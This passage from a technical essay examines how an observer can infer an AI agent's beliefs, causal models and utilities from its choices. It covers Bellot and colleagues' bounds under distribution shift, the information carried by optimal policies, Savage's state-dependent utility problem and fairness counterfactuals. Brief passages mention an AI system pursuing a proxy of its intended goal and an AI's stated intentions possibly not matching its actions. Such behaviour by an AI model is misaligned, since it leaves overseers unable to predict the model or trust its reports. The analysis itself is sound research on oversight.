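(E_a[Y | c, z] · P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)) / (P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z))

The observer can rule out a if and only if the lowest value for some b is greater than the highest value for a. The term 1 − P(z) is the share of cases in which z doesn't occur by itself. In the worst case, all of these cases look like c after the shift, and in each one b fails and a succeeds.

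This makes predictions about particular patients harder than predictions about patients in general. Suppose 80 per cent of patients already have a blood pressure of 1, and among them treatment 1 succeeds for 90 per cent and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, whether or not they have headaches. The results depend on whether the agent knows that its patient has a headache, and on how common headaches are among patients with this blood pressure:

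| What the agent observes | Lowest success rate, treatment 1 | Highest success rate, treatment 0 | Can the observer exclude treatment 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 72% | 36% | yes |
| a headache, which half of them have | 60% | 47% | yes |
| a headache, which a tenth of them have | 26% | 77% | no |

If headaches are rare, most patients with headaches after the shift might be people whose blood pressure the drug has changed, and the record doesn't show how such people respond. An observer who knew that blood pressure had no effect on headaches could do better, but the theorem doesn't assume the observer knows this.

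The "if" half of the theorem holds because a decision can't be optimal if its best possible result is worse than another's worst possible result. For the "only if" half, Bellot and colleagues construct a compatible model in which the suspect decision does as well as possible and every other decision does as badly as possible. The equation for the outcome compares the patient's actual blood pressure with what the outside factors would have produced. If the two match, the equation gives the usual outcome. A mismatch means that somebody intervened, and the equation then gives 1 for the suspect decision and 0 for any other. Nobody intervened while the observer was collecting the record, so the model fits the record perfectly. After the shift, the suspect decision is the best one in this model unless another decision's lowest possible value exceeds the suspect decision's highest.

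Such a model amounts to an extreme kind of hidden common cause, though it may look contrived. Patients with naturally low blood pressure, for example, might have some condition that also reverses their response to treatment. A more serious objection is that the theorem doesn't separate far-fetched models from plausible ones, so the range shows what the agent might prefer, not what it probably prefers. Bellot and colleagues mention this as a possible limitation and contrast their method with that of Bengio and colleagues, who give each candidate model a probability based on the data. But probabilities wouldn't solve the problem here. Model A and Model B fit the record equally well, so no amount of data would change the odds set by the observer's prior.

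### Knowledge that narrows the range

An agent may be grounded in several environments, for example because it has worked in clinics with different rules. Suppose a shift will set both blood pressure and diet to particular values, which occur together in only 30 per cent of patients. Among those patients, treatment 1 succeeds for 90 per cent and treatment 0 for 30 per cent. From this record the observer can infer only that, after the shift, treatment 1 will succeed for at least 27 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for at most 79 per cent. Now suppose the agent is also grounded in a clinic that puts everybody on the diet, where 80 per cent of patients have the right blood pressure and the success rates among them are the same. The observer can then infer that treatment 1 will succeed for at least 72 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for at most 44 per cent, and can therefore exclude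 treatment 0.

Bellot and colleagues' second theorem generalises this by using, for each decision, whichever environment gives the best bound, so an extra environment can never widen the range. They state this theorem as an "if and only if" too, but their proof that the bound is exact covers only two environments, and the "only if" half can fail with three. Suppose half the patients have the right blood pressure, half have the right diet and a quarter have both, and neither affects the other. The agent is grounded in this environment and in two clinics, one that fixes only diet and one that fixes only blood pressure. In all three, treatment 1 has cured everybody and treatment 0 has cured nobody.

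Any single environment shows the results of the combined shift for at most half the patients, so the theorem implies only that treatment 1 succeeds for at least 50 per cent and treatment 0 for at most 50 per cent. The observer cannot exclude either treatment from these bounds. But the two clinics show the results for different halves, which have only a quarter of all patients in common. Together they cover three quarters of the patients, so treatment 1 must succeed for at least 75 per cent and treatment 0 for at most 25 per cent, and the observer can exclude treatment 0.

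The range also narrows if the observer knows that some variables have no hidden common cause. In the medical example, if nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and the outcome, patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1 show how the other patients would respond. Among them, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time, so the gap is exactly 0.5 and the agent will choose treatment 1. This assumption excludes both Model A and Model B.

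A weaker assumption is that blood pressure and the outcome have no hidden common cause once we know some other variable, such as whether the patient exercises. Suppose half of the patients whose blood pressure is 1 exercise, and treatment 0 succeeds for 75 per cent of those who do and 25 per cent of those who don't, while treatment 1 succeeds for everyone in both groups. The observer still doesn't know what share of all patients will exercise once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The share is at least 20 per cent, because that many already exercise and have a blood pressure of 1, and at most 80 per cent, because another 20 per cent have a blood pressure of 1 and don't exercise. Treatment 0 will therefore succeed for between 35 and 65 per cent of patients, and treatment 1 for all of them. The gap between the two success rates is between 0.35 and 0.65, a much narrower range than the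 original −0.4 to 0.8.

Such an assumption has to hold in the agent's model as well as in the world. Grounding guarantees only that the agent has the right frequencies, so it might still believe in a common cause that doesn't exist. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the agent that there is no common cause so that it can update its model, but the observer then has to trust the agent to make the update.

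### Shifts that the observer can't fully describe

So far both the observer and the agent have known what the shift does. Often they know only which part of the environment will change. For example, a hospital might tell the agent that its new patients' blood pressure has different causes, without saying what they are. Bellot and colleagues prove in their third theorem that the observer then can't rule out any decision, and that the preference gap can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the record contains.

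Suppose the agent thinks that the shift will reverse every patient's blood pressure, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Then no patient will have the blood pressure they had in the record, so the record contains no evidence about how any of them will respond. A compatible model can let one treatment succeed for all of them and the other for none. After the shift, the agent might therefore abandon even a treatment that has always worked.

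The fourth theorem shows how data from the new setting can help, even without outcomes. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI system for older patients. The hospital and the agent both know that 90 per cent of these patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40 per cent of the original patients. The agent sees each patient's blood pressure before deciding, and the observer wants to predict its choice when the blood pressure is 1.

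We can treat the older patients as the same five cases, with a new and unknown process setting their blood pressure. In the original record, 40 per cent of all patients had a blood pressure of 1 and recovered with treatment 1. At worst, the 10 per cent of older patients whose blood pressure is 0 all come from this group. That leaves 30 of the 90 per cent with a blood pressure of 1, so treatment 1 succeeds for at least 33 per cent of them. By similar reasoning, treatment 0 succeeds for at most 80 out of 90, or 89 per cent. Treatment 1's success rate minus treatment 0's is therefore at least −0.56, which Bellot and colleagues give as −0.55.

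For the gap in the other direction, their formula gives a lower limit of −1, which is uninformative. They point out that the theorem doesn't always give the best possible bound, and this one can be improved. The formula implicitly lets treatment 1 succeed for more than 100 per cent of patients. Capping its success rate at 100 per cent raises the limit to −0.89, but neither figure is enough to exclude a treatment.

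Covariate data of this kind can be decisive when the original record is stronger. In the example where 80 per cent of patients had a blood pressure of 1 and the treatments succeeded for 90 and 20 per cent of them, the observer can rule out treatment 0 if more than 64 per cent of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1.

### Agents that are only roughly grounded or rational

No real agent has exactly the right frequencies. Bellot and colleagues therefore also consider approximate grounding, in which the agent's probabilities need only be close to the observed ones. In the medical example, they allow a total variation distance of 0.1 for each treatment, so the agent's probability for any event can differ from the true frequency by up to ten percentage points.

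With exact grounding, the lower limits of the gap were −0.4 in favour of treatment 1 and −0.8 in favour of treatment 0. With approximate grounding, Bellot and colleagues give −0.55 and −0.88. They got these figures by drawing random distributions close to the true one and taking the lowest result, which tends to miss the extremes. The exact limits are −0.6 and −0.9. The gap in favour of treatment 1 depends on one frequency for each treatment, and an agent can be wrong by 0.1 about each, so the limit falls by 0.2. The limit for treatment 0 falls by only 0.1 because one of the relevant frequencies is already zero.

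An agent may also fail to notice small differences in expected utility. If it reliably avoids a decision only when another is better by more than some threshold λ, the observer can exclude a decision only when the gap exceeds λ in every compatible model. When the record puts treatment 1 at 72 per cent or more and treatment 0 at 36 per cent or less, the gap is at least 0.36, so the observer can exclude treatment 0 if λ is below 0.36. If the agent is an exact maximiser, the observer can exclude treatment 0 if the agent's probabilities are within 0.18 of the true frequencies. The range widens again if the agent is pursuing something that is only correlated with the utility in the record.

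All these limits assume that the variables don't affect each other in loops, so they may be wrong for systems with feedback. They also assume an unlimited record, and a short one would add statistical error. Levine suggests measuring such errors for Richens and Everitt's switching procedure, starting with two-variable environments, where the compatible set can be calculated exactly.

### What the result owes to grounding

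The agent's choices hardly matter in any of these calculations. The observer uses the frequencies of outcomes under each decision, and a randomised trial at the hospital would have supplied the same frequencies. An observer who knows the agent's utility and assumes that the agent is grounded can already work out which treatment it prefers in the original environment, so watching it choose adds nothing. Model A and Model B both lead it to treatment 1. The theorems narrow down what the agent could believe by assuming that its beliefs match the record.

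In their summary of the work, Bellot and colleagues call this assumption competence, but it requires more than making good decisions. Ben, for example, makes the best possible use of his button without being grounded. Bellot and colleagues suggest that grounding might be reasonable for a system trained in the environment by reinforcement learning. But in the medical example, a system can earn the highest reward by learning only that treatment 1 succeeds more often, without learning anything about blood pressure.

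Suppose the agent has learned the overall success rates of 60 and 40 per cent, but not how they vary with blood pressure. Its model could then treat a blood pressure of 1 as almost never occurring. The agent could believe anything about what would happen if everybody's blood pressure were set to 1, so the gap could again be anywhere from −1 to 1. The agent has to be right about how the results vary with the variable that the shift will change, as well as about the average results.

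Without any grounding, the observer learns from a choice only that the agent expects the chosen decision to be at least as good as the others in the original environment. In the record that allowed the observer to exclude treatment 0, the success rates were 90 and 20 per cent among the 80 per cent of patients with a blood pressure of 1. An ungrounded agent might prescribe treatment 1 because it wrongly believes that such patients are rare and that the treatment works well for everybody else. Its behaviour would be perfect until the shift set everybody's blood pressure to 1, when it would switch to treatment 0, the decision that the theorem rules out for a grounded agent. Lu and colleagues found the same problem in agents that pursue goals over many steps.

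Bellot and colleagues don't use the agent's own answers about what it would do after the shift, because they aren't sure that what an AI system says will match what it does. Their framework also covers a separate problem, the agent's beliefs about harm and fairness, which depend on what would have happened to the same patient under other circumstances.

### How much information a policy contains

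We can measure how much an agent's choices reveal without the record. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. The agent always sees the state, and its policy names one action for every state. The observer knows the agent's reward, which depends on the state, and knows that the policy is the best one for collecting that reward over time. Before seeing the policy, the observer considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. Harwood and colleagues prove that the policy then conveys exactly

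n · log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. One bit is the amount that halves the set of possibilities.

The proof works by counting policies. With m choices in each of n states, there are m^n policies. In almost every environment exactly one of them is best, because ties between policies have probability zero. Each policy is best in an equal share of the environments. To show this, Harwood and colleagues take any two policies and swap the effects of their actions wherever they differ. This turns each environment where one policy is best into an environment where the other is best, without changing the volume of the set. Learning which policy is best therefore reduces the possibilities by a factor of m^n, which is n · log₂ m bits of information. The result is the same whether the agent adds up rewards over a fixed period, discounts later rewards or maximises the long-run average.

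Suppose a lamp is either lit or dark, and at each step the agent presses one of two buttons. Each button has some probability of leaving the lamp lit, which may depend on whether the lamp is already lit, so the environment has four unknown probabilities. An agent that wants the lamp lit as often as possible presses the better button in each state. Its policy conveys 2 · log₂ 2 = 2 bits, one for the choice of button in each state. If the agent presses the left button when the lamp is dark, the observer's average estimate of that button's probability rises from one half to two thirds, and the estimate for the right button falls to one third. But each probability could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

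In larger environments, an optimal policy gives less information about each transition probability. An environment with n states and m actions has n · m · (n − 1) independent transition probabilities. With 20 states and 5 actions, the size that Richens and colleagues used in their experiment, there are 1,900. An optimal policy conveys 20 · log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, which is roughly a fortieth of a bit per probability. A grounded agent's record, by contrast, gives the observer the exact frequencies of the outcomes that follow each decision.

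The formula holds if the observer's prior treats the actions alike. For other priors, n · log₂ m is the most an observer can learn from a policy on average. An observer who already knew the best action in every state, for example, would learn nothing. The same limit applies to each additional goal, so the observer would need to see optimal policies for at least 41 different rewards to learn an average of one bit per probability in the larger environment. This helps explain why Richens and colleagues need an agent that succeeds at a great many goals.

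Harwood and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on the implicit model of the world that an optimal agent needs. The result concerns only what an observer could infer from the policy, so it doesn't show that the agent stores such a model or uses it to plan. If the agent is optimal only by the standards of its own beliefs, the same calculation gives the information its policy conveys about those beliefs. Harwood and colleagues have not yet extended the result to policies that are only nearly optimal, use memory or involve chance. In every version, the observer must know what the agent is rewarded for.

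## Whether the agent's utility is known

A woman takes an umbrella to work on a cloudy morning. She may think that rain is unlikely but hate getting wet, or she may think that it is fairly likely and mind less. Suppose she puts the chance of rain at 0.2 and that, compared with leaving the umbrella at home, taking it gains her 10 if it rains and loses her 1 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is then

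0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

If she puts the chance at 0.5 instead, with a gain of 4 and a loss of 1.6, it is

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.2

Watching her choose among other things to carry wouldn't show which description is right. For example, a raincoat with 70 per cent of the umbrella's benefit in the rain and half its inconvenience in dry weather is worth 1.0 under both descriptions.

The second description multiplies the probability of rain by 2.5 and divides the utilities in the rain by 2.5, then does the same for dry weather with 0.625. Any other positive factors would also leave her choices the same. If the new probabilities don't add up to 1, they can all be divided by their sum, which changes the value of every option in the same proportion. We can therefore learn only the product of probability and utility in each state from her choices, where a state is one way things might turn out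 regardless of what she does.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2025) gives a case where the utility clearly depends on the state. A neurological disease has left a man paralysed, and his wife doesn't know whether he will recover within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he did. If it would be worth twice as much, and she gives him an even chance of recovering, she would exchange two dollars payable if he stays paralysed for one dollar payable if he recovers. An observer who assumed that money was equally valuable to her either way would conclude that she puts his chance of recovery at two thirds.

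### Savage's convention

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that seems to solve the problem. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. If the ranking satisfies his axioms, it determines a single probability distribution and a utility that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. One axiom, according to *Context-dependent Utilities*, concerns acts that have the same consequence in every state. The agent's preference between two such acts must not depend on which event has occurred. This excludes an agent who prefers cold drinks to hot ones in the sun but hot ones to cold in the rain.

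But the axiom restricts only the order of her preferences in each state, not their strength. She could prefer hot drinks in all weather but care more about the difference when it rains. To get a single probability, Savage also requires each consequence to have the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that the rescaled pairs represent the same ranking, so they satisfy the same axioms. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, therefore calls the requirement a convention. The axioms don't imply it, and no choice between Savage's acts could test it.

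Baccelli retells an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane that shows how arbitrary the convention can be. Suppose the pound will be worth one dollar if the government wins an election and two dollars if it loses. A voter thinks the two results equally likely, and a dollar is worth the same to her after either. When bets pay in dollars, she doesn't mind which side she backs, so the chance of a government win seems to be one half. When bets pay in pounds, she values a pound paid if the government loses twice as much as a pound paid if it wins, so the chance seems to be one third. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her after either result can explain all her choices, and so can an observer who assumes this of a pound.

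Karni shows that watching her learn doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. After a forecast of rain, the umbrella carrier's probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.5 on the first description and from 0.5 to 0.8 on the second. The umbrella is now worth 4.5 on the first and 2.88 on the second, and the raincoat is worth 3.25 and 2.08. Both items are worth 0.64 times as much on the second description as on the first, so the umbrella still ranks above the raincoat on both.

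The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in a 1971 letter, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. According to Tsakas, Savage replied that the problem was serious but that he would live with it for want of anything better. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that many probabilities fit the same ranking and give an economic reason for choosing one. Others treat the probability as only a parameter in a model of choice. On that view, there is no true belief for the observer to get wrong.

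That defence works only while the agent keeps facing the same kind of choice. Suppose the woman visits a town where she knows that it rains one day in ten. On the first description, the umbrella is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, so she would take it. On the second, it is worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1.6 = −1.04, so she would leave it behind. Relying on a wrong description can also do harm. *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (Grant and Karni, 2002) considers someone who uses the probabilities and utilities supplied by the convention to design an incentive contract for an agent. The contract can lead the agent to act against the designer's interests.

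### The probabilities over contexts

Halpern and Piermont let an agent's utility depend on the context, so its ranking of interventions doesn't fix its probabilities over contexts. They don't work out how free these probabilities are, but it follows in two lines. Choose any positive number k(c) for each context c, and let N = Σ_c k(c) · P(c). Then set

P′(c) = k(c) · P(c) / N and u′(x) = u(x) / k(c) for every full setting x with context c

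EU′(a) = Σ_c P′(c) · u′(x(a, c)) = Σ_c P(c) · u(x(a, c)) / N = EU(a) / N

The factor k(c) cancels because no intervention changes the context. Every action's expected utility is divided by the same N, so the ranking of the actions and the equations that determine x(a, c) stay the same.

Ada, for example, gives the mains an even chance of being live and values a lit lamp at 1. She would rank her more than 10^91 actions the same way if she gave the mains an 80 per cent chance of being live and valued a lit lamp at 0.625 when the mains was live and 2.5 when it was dead. Pressing the button would still be worth 0.9 and doing nothing 0.45. These values are plausible, since people want a lamp more during a power cut.

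If somebody forces the indicator on, Ada's probability that the lamp is lit is 45 per cent on the first description and 72 per cent on the second. An observer who has identified all the equations still can't tell which probability she assigns under this intervention.

If the observer assumed that Ada cares only about the lamp, and equally in every context, they could recover some of her probabilities. She would be indifferent between having the lamp lit only when the mains is live and having it lit only when the mains is dead, so she must put the chance that it is live at one half. For the bulbs, the observer would get only a range. Ada would rather have the lamp lit when the mains is live and both bulbs are sound than have it lit whenever at least one bulb is blown, so she must put the chance that both are sound above two thirds. Her actual figure is 81 per cent, but none of her other preferences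 narrows the range further. Savage gets exact numbers because his agent can divide events into less and less probable parts, whereas the panel has only eight contexts.

Schenone's bets require a similar assumption, that money is worth the same to the agent whatever happens. If the value of a dollar depended only on the variable she was betting on, the probabilities he infers from her bets would be wrong, but the arrows would still be correct, because forcing some other variable could change her bets only by changing her beliefs.

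### What the other views take for granted

Ellis and Thysen's observer can manage without knowing the agent's utility only if the agent cares about a single variable. Suppose a doctor thinks that drugs affect health only through tangles, but also dislikes plaque for its own sake. When the observer makes tangles independent of everything else, the doctor still prefers the drug that leaves less plaque. The observer would wrongly conclude that the doctor believes drugs also affect health in another way.

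Richens and Everitt's observer needs the utility to convert switching points into probabilities, but could recover some of the graph without it. If an agent's guess about the lamp changes at a different point depending on whether somebody forces the indicator on or off, the indicator matters to the agent somehow. To conclude that the agent thinks the indicator affects the lamp, the observer has to know that the reward for a correct guess doesn't depend on the indicator.

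The same technique can sometimes also measure the utility. In the guessing task where a correct guess of 1 pays double, the observer could announce that somebody will force X to 1 with probability r and to 0 otherwise. The agent's own beliefs about X then don't matter, and it switches to guessing 1 at r = 1/3, whereas with equal payoffs it would switch at r = 1/2. The observer could calculate the ratio of the payoffs from this switching point and use it to interpret the agent's other switching points. This requires the agent to believe the announced probabilities, and to value a correct guess just as much when somebody has forced the answer.

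Bellot and colleagues normally put the utility in the observer's record, but they also consider an AI system that has learned to pursue something slightly different. In their medical example, the observer sees a biomarker that shows whether a patient has recovered, but the system has its own notion of recovery and maximises that. The observer knows only that, when the biomarker shows recovery, the system agrees at least 90 per cent of the time. If a second drug then sets everybody's blood pressure to 1, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0, by the system's own standard, is at least

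0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64

and the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. Here 0.4 and 0.2 are the shares of patients who have a blood pressure of 1 anyway and recover under each treatment. With the utility itself in the record, the limits were −0.4 and −0.8. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's notion relates to the biomarker, the 0.9 becomes 0 and both limits fall to −1, which is no information at all.

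The first limit falls mainly because the condition covers only patients whose biomarker shows recovery, so the system might count all the others as recovered too. Even without the 10 per cent of disagreements, the limit would be −0.6. A one-sided condition like this can never exclude a treatment, because the limit is at most a share of patients minus 1, which is never positive. If the condition also required agreement about at least 90 per cent of the patients whose biomarker shows illness, the first limit would be −0.46.

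With a better record, two-sided agreement could be enough for the observer to exclude treatment 0. In the stronger version of the example, the record alone puts treatment 1 ahead by at least 0.36, and 90 per cent agreement in both directions would still leave it ahead by at least 0.22.

### Different motives with the same choices

Rescaling changes how strongly an agent wants things in each state, but not which things it wants. Sometimes a choice doesn't even reveal which outcome somebody wants. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only players left in the last round of a poker game. Alice has four tens, which lose only if Bob holds the two cards he needs for a straight flush. Bob has raised, and she can only call or fold. She may want his money, or she may be more interested in Bob himself and want him to win, hoping that it will put him in a good mood.

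| | Thinks Bob has the worse hand | Thinks Bob has the straight flush |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win the money | calls | folds |
| Wants Bob to win | folds | calls |

If she calls, either she expects to win and wants to, or she expects to lose and wants to. Her earlier play might not show which, since she could have played hard to make Bob's final victory more satisfying. Asking her might not help either, because people have reasons to be dishonest about both poker and romance. Letting her raise as well could rule out some explanations, but it would introduce others, such as a plan to trick Bob into folding. Showing her Bob's cards before she decides would reveal what she wants, but it would also replace the belief that the observer was trying to discover.

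In some cases no amount of data of the same kind can help. Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. Suppose the responder thinks any share below 40 per cent is unfair. Accepting an unfair share upsets her by an amount F, and by refusing it she expects to gain an amount I from better offers in later games. She accepts an unfair share s only if

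s > F + I

Her choices therefore depend on the sum of a taste and a belief. She refuses anything below 20 per cent whether F is 0.15 and I is 0.05, or F is 0.05 and I is 0.15.

Suppose a proposer meets her in a game that both know won't be repeated. Only F counts, so the lowest share she will accept is about 15 per cent on the first account and 5 per cent on the second. A proposer who is 90 per cent sure of the second account does best to offer just over 5 per cent. If the first is true, she refuses and both get nothing. Watching any number of earlier games would leave him 90 per cent sure, because both accounts predict them equally well.

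Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's reward function from its policy, have the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, explain that a policy typically does not fully determine the reward function. Earlier work had established how ambiguous the reward function remains for optimal agents and for "Boltzmann-rational" agents, which are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones.

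For example, a robot that always drives to A rather than B might value A at 10 and B at either 1 or 9. If the road to A deteriorates so that the robot gets there only half the time, and otherwise gets nothing, trying to reach A is worth 5 on average. The robot would keep going to A if it values B at 1, but switch to B if it values B at 9. So even an observer who knows exactly how the robot thinks the roads work, but not how much it values B, can't predict what it will do after the change.

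Skalse and Abate study agents that don't discount future rewards at a constant rate. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. It prefers a reward of 3 in six days to a reward of 2 in five days, but it prefers 2 today to 3 tomorrow. This kind of discounting seems to describe people better than a constant rate does. Skalse and Abate prove that for such agents, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough of the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy.

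### Ways of separating belief from utility

An observer could pay the agent in a currency that is worth the same to her in every state, but he can't tell from her bets whether a currency meets this condition. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wanted to measure beliefs through bets before Savage did, started from an "ethically neutral" event, one that the agent doesn't care about in itself. Some of his followers conclude that an event is ethically neutral and has a probability of one half if she doesn't mind whether she wins a prize when it happens or when it doesn't. Baccelli replies that an event with a probability of one third would also pass this test if prizes were worth twice as much to her when it happened.

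Tsakas proposes betting on something else. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial and has a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. His wife knows the odds but not which one he got. She cares whether he recovers but, beyond that, not which he took. The observer can therefore offer her bets on whether he got the drug, some that count only if he recovers and others that count only if he doesn't. Within each set of bets, money has a constant value to her.

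Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance that he took the drug at 75 per cent if he recovered, and at one third if he didn't. If R is her overall probability of recovery, then

0.75 × R + (1/3) × (1 − R) = 0.5

so R is 0.4. Her probability that he would recover on the placebo is 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.2, which is what she would have believed without the trial. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in econometrics, because it replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. It is still an assumption, and it would fail if the drug had side effects that she minded. The method also requires that she thinks the drug makes a difference. Otherwise both of her conditional probabilities would be 50 per cent, and any value of R would satisfy the equation.

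Varying the stakes is of limited use. If the wife values each dollar twice as much after a recovery, she does so whether the bet is for ten dollars or a thousand, and the observer makes the same mistake at both. Tsakas describes two methods from 1999, one by Karni and one by Jaffray and Karni, that assume bounded utilities and approach the agent's true beliefs as the stakes grow without limit. Using either method would require paying out enormous sums or asking the agent about hypothetical ones.

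The observer could also use known probabilities, as in the town where it rains one day in ten. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) supplements the agent's ranking of acts with a ranking of lotteries, each of which has stated chances for every combination of state and prize. If the two rankings agree within each state, they determine a unique probability over the states that matter to her, even though her utility depends on the state. But many of these lotteries are imaginary. Nobody can offer the wife a 30 per cent chance that her husband recovers, so the observer must again rely on what she says she would choose.

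Jacques Drèze found another solution in 1961, for agents who can influence which state occurs. Rescaling preserves the agent's ranking because N is the same for every option. If her actions change the probabilities of the states, N differs between actions, and rescaling can change the ranking. Drèze and Rustichini's *State-dependent utility and decision theory* (2000) surveys this approach. The agent's choices determine her beliefs completely if she can vary the probabilities in every direction, and partly if she can't. Drèze's approach doesn't work for Halpern and Piermont's exogenous variables, because no action can alter them. If somebody could switch Ada's mains on and off, the analyst could model the mains as endogenous. Her preference between a lit lamp with the mains forced live and one with the mains forced dead would then not depend on how likely she thought a power cut was.

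In a second paper from the same year, Baccelli (2019) concludes that even influence doesn't overcome the problem in general. One reason is that exerting influence may be unpleasant in itself, as a strict diet is. In Karni's framework, each action can have its own direct effect on how well off the agent is, and an observer can mistake the change in N for part of that effect. Karni solves this by watching how the agent's choices change as she receives information, because the same piece of news changes N by different amounts for different actions. This requires that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, that the observer knows how likely each piece of news is in each state, and that the possible news is varied enough. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* uses a related set-up, in which the agent chooses an action and a bet for each observation she might make. Bets that are worth the same to her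 in every state then produce a recognisable pattern in her choices.

Robert Nau, whose view Baccelli discusses, thinks that true probabilities make sense only as something people report. The observer then has to trust the report, and Alice has good reasons not to tell the truth about her hand.

Assumptions about rationality rule out some rival explanations. An agent that always picks the worst option by some utility makes the same choices as one that always picks the best option by the negative of that utility, so the observer has to assume that the agent is trying to succeed. But assuming that it maximises expected utility doesn't remove the problem of rescaling. Baccelli shows that the beliefs of some agents that don't maximise expected utility are easier to identify. A cautious agent might have several probability distributions in mind and judge each option by the one that makes it look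 worst. The agent may then judge different options by different distributions, so rescaling can fail for the same reason as when an agent influences the states. If the distributions are varied enough, and the utility in a state doesn't depend on which option the agent chose, the agent's choices identify all the distributions. Under the same assumptions, an expected-utility maximiser's choices don't identify its beliefs.

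## Whether choices can reveal beliefs about what would have happened

A cellar lamp has one switch in the cellar and another in the hall. Someone set the cellar switch by tossing a coin, and nobody in the hall can see that switch or the lamp. Hana thinks the hall switch does nothing. Ivo thinks flipping either switch changes whether the lamp is on. Let U be the position of the cellar switch, X the position of the hall switch and Y the state of the lamp, each 0 or 1. Hana's equation is Y = U. Ivo's is Y = U when X = 0 and Y = 1 − U when X = 1.

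| Cellar switch (U) | Hall switch (X) | Lamp, according to Hana | Lamp, according to Ivo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | dark | dark |
| 0 | 1 | dark | lit |
| 1 | 0 | lit | lit |
| 1 | 1 | lit | dark |

Both agents value a lit lamp at 1 and a dark one at 0, and the observer knows this. Both expect the lamp to be lit half the time whether they set X to 0 or 1, so they are indifferent between the two settings. If a second coin toss put the hall switch where it is now, they also agree on how often each combination of X and Y occurs, and on what happens if somebody forces the lamp on or off. No evidence from watching or changing X and Y would favour one model over the other.

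Yet Hana and Ivo disagree in every case about what would have happened with the hall switch in the other position. In Hana's model the switch never affects the lamp, while in Ivo's it always does, turning the lamp on exactly as often as off. If X is 0 and the lamp is lit, Hana is certain that it would also have been lit with X at 1, and Ivo is certain that it would have been dark.

Richens and Everitt's observer can announce any mixture of shifts on the hall switch and the lamp, but Hana and Ivo would give the same answers. The observer would draw no arrow from the hall switch to the lamp for either of them, although the hall switch appears in Ivo's equation for the lamp.

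### What good average performance reveals

Richens and colleagues recovered transition probabilities from a robot that had to keep its failure rate below a limit on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average, and allows it to choose at random. As before, the agent commits to a gate opening either at most k times in n pulls or more than k times. The observer records the probability of each commitment for every k from 0 to n and every transition. Regret here means the fraction of the best possible chance of success that the agent loses.

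An average is enough because a false belief makes the agent fail at a share of the goals that matches the size of its error. Suppose the gate opens 70 per cent of the time but the robot thinks it opens 60 per cent. If n is large, the robot makes the wrong commitment whenever k is between 60 and 70 per cent of n, and it nearly always fails at those goals. These are a tenth of the gate's goals, so the robot's average regret over all the gate's goals is about 10 per cent.

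Nayebi proves that the error in the recovered probabilities, averaged over all transitions, is at most

t/√n + δ/c + a term of order 1/n

where δ is the average regret, c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and γ is any number between 0 and ½ that the analyst cares to pick. With n = 1,000, an average regret of 2 per cent and γ = 0.25, the first two terms come to about 8.5 percentage points.

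That is a useful limit for a lamp with two states, but not for a large environment. With 20 possible next states, the average transition probability is 5 per cent, so an agent that always committed to "at most k times" would have an average error of only about 5 per cent without knowing anything. The average can also be low when the error about one important transition is large.

If choosing an action amounts to intervening, the recovered probabilities give the effects of interventions. If the probabilities after choosing an action and after intervening differ by at most ε, the limit on the error rises by ε. But Nayebi states that even the exact probabilities don't, in general, determine what would have happened after a different action. Hana's and Ivo's models show why, if somebody tosses a new coin for the cellar switch before every step. In both models, the lamp has an even chance of being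 lit after either action, so the same policies are best for every goal that concerns the lamp. The agent takes only one action at each step, and no goal depends on what would have happened if it had taken the other action with the same toss.

Unless the environment involves no chance, determining what would have happened under a different action requires further assumptions about the noise and about how the same noise would affect the outcomes of different actions.

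### Beliefs about fairness

Many ideas of fairness and harm depend on what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances. Bellot and colleagues think it conceivable that people will hold AI systems morally accountable for the harm and unfairness they cause, so they ask what an observer can learn about a system's beliefs about harm and fairness. As before, the agent is grounded and the observer has a record of what followed each decision.

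For fairness they adapt a definition that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Let Z be a protected attribute, such as sex, with 0 for women and 1 for men. The fairness gap of a decision d is

E[Y if d and Z = 1 | Z is actually 0] − E[Y if d | Z is actually 0]

The first term is the average utility the system believes women would have had if they had been men, and the second is the utility it believes they do have. Bellot and colleagues say the system "intends" to be fair if the gap between the two is zero for every decision and in every context.

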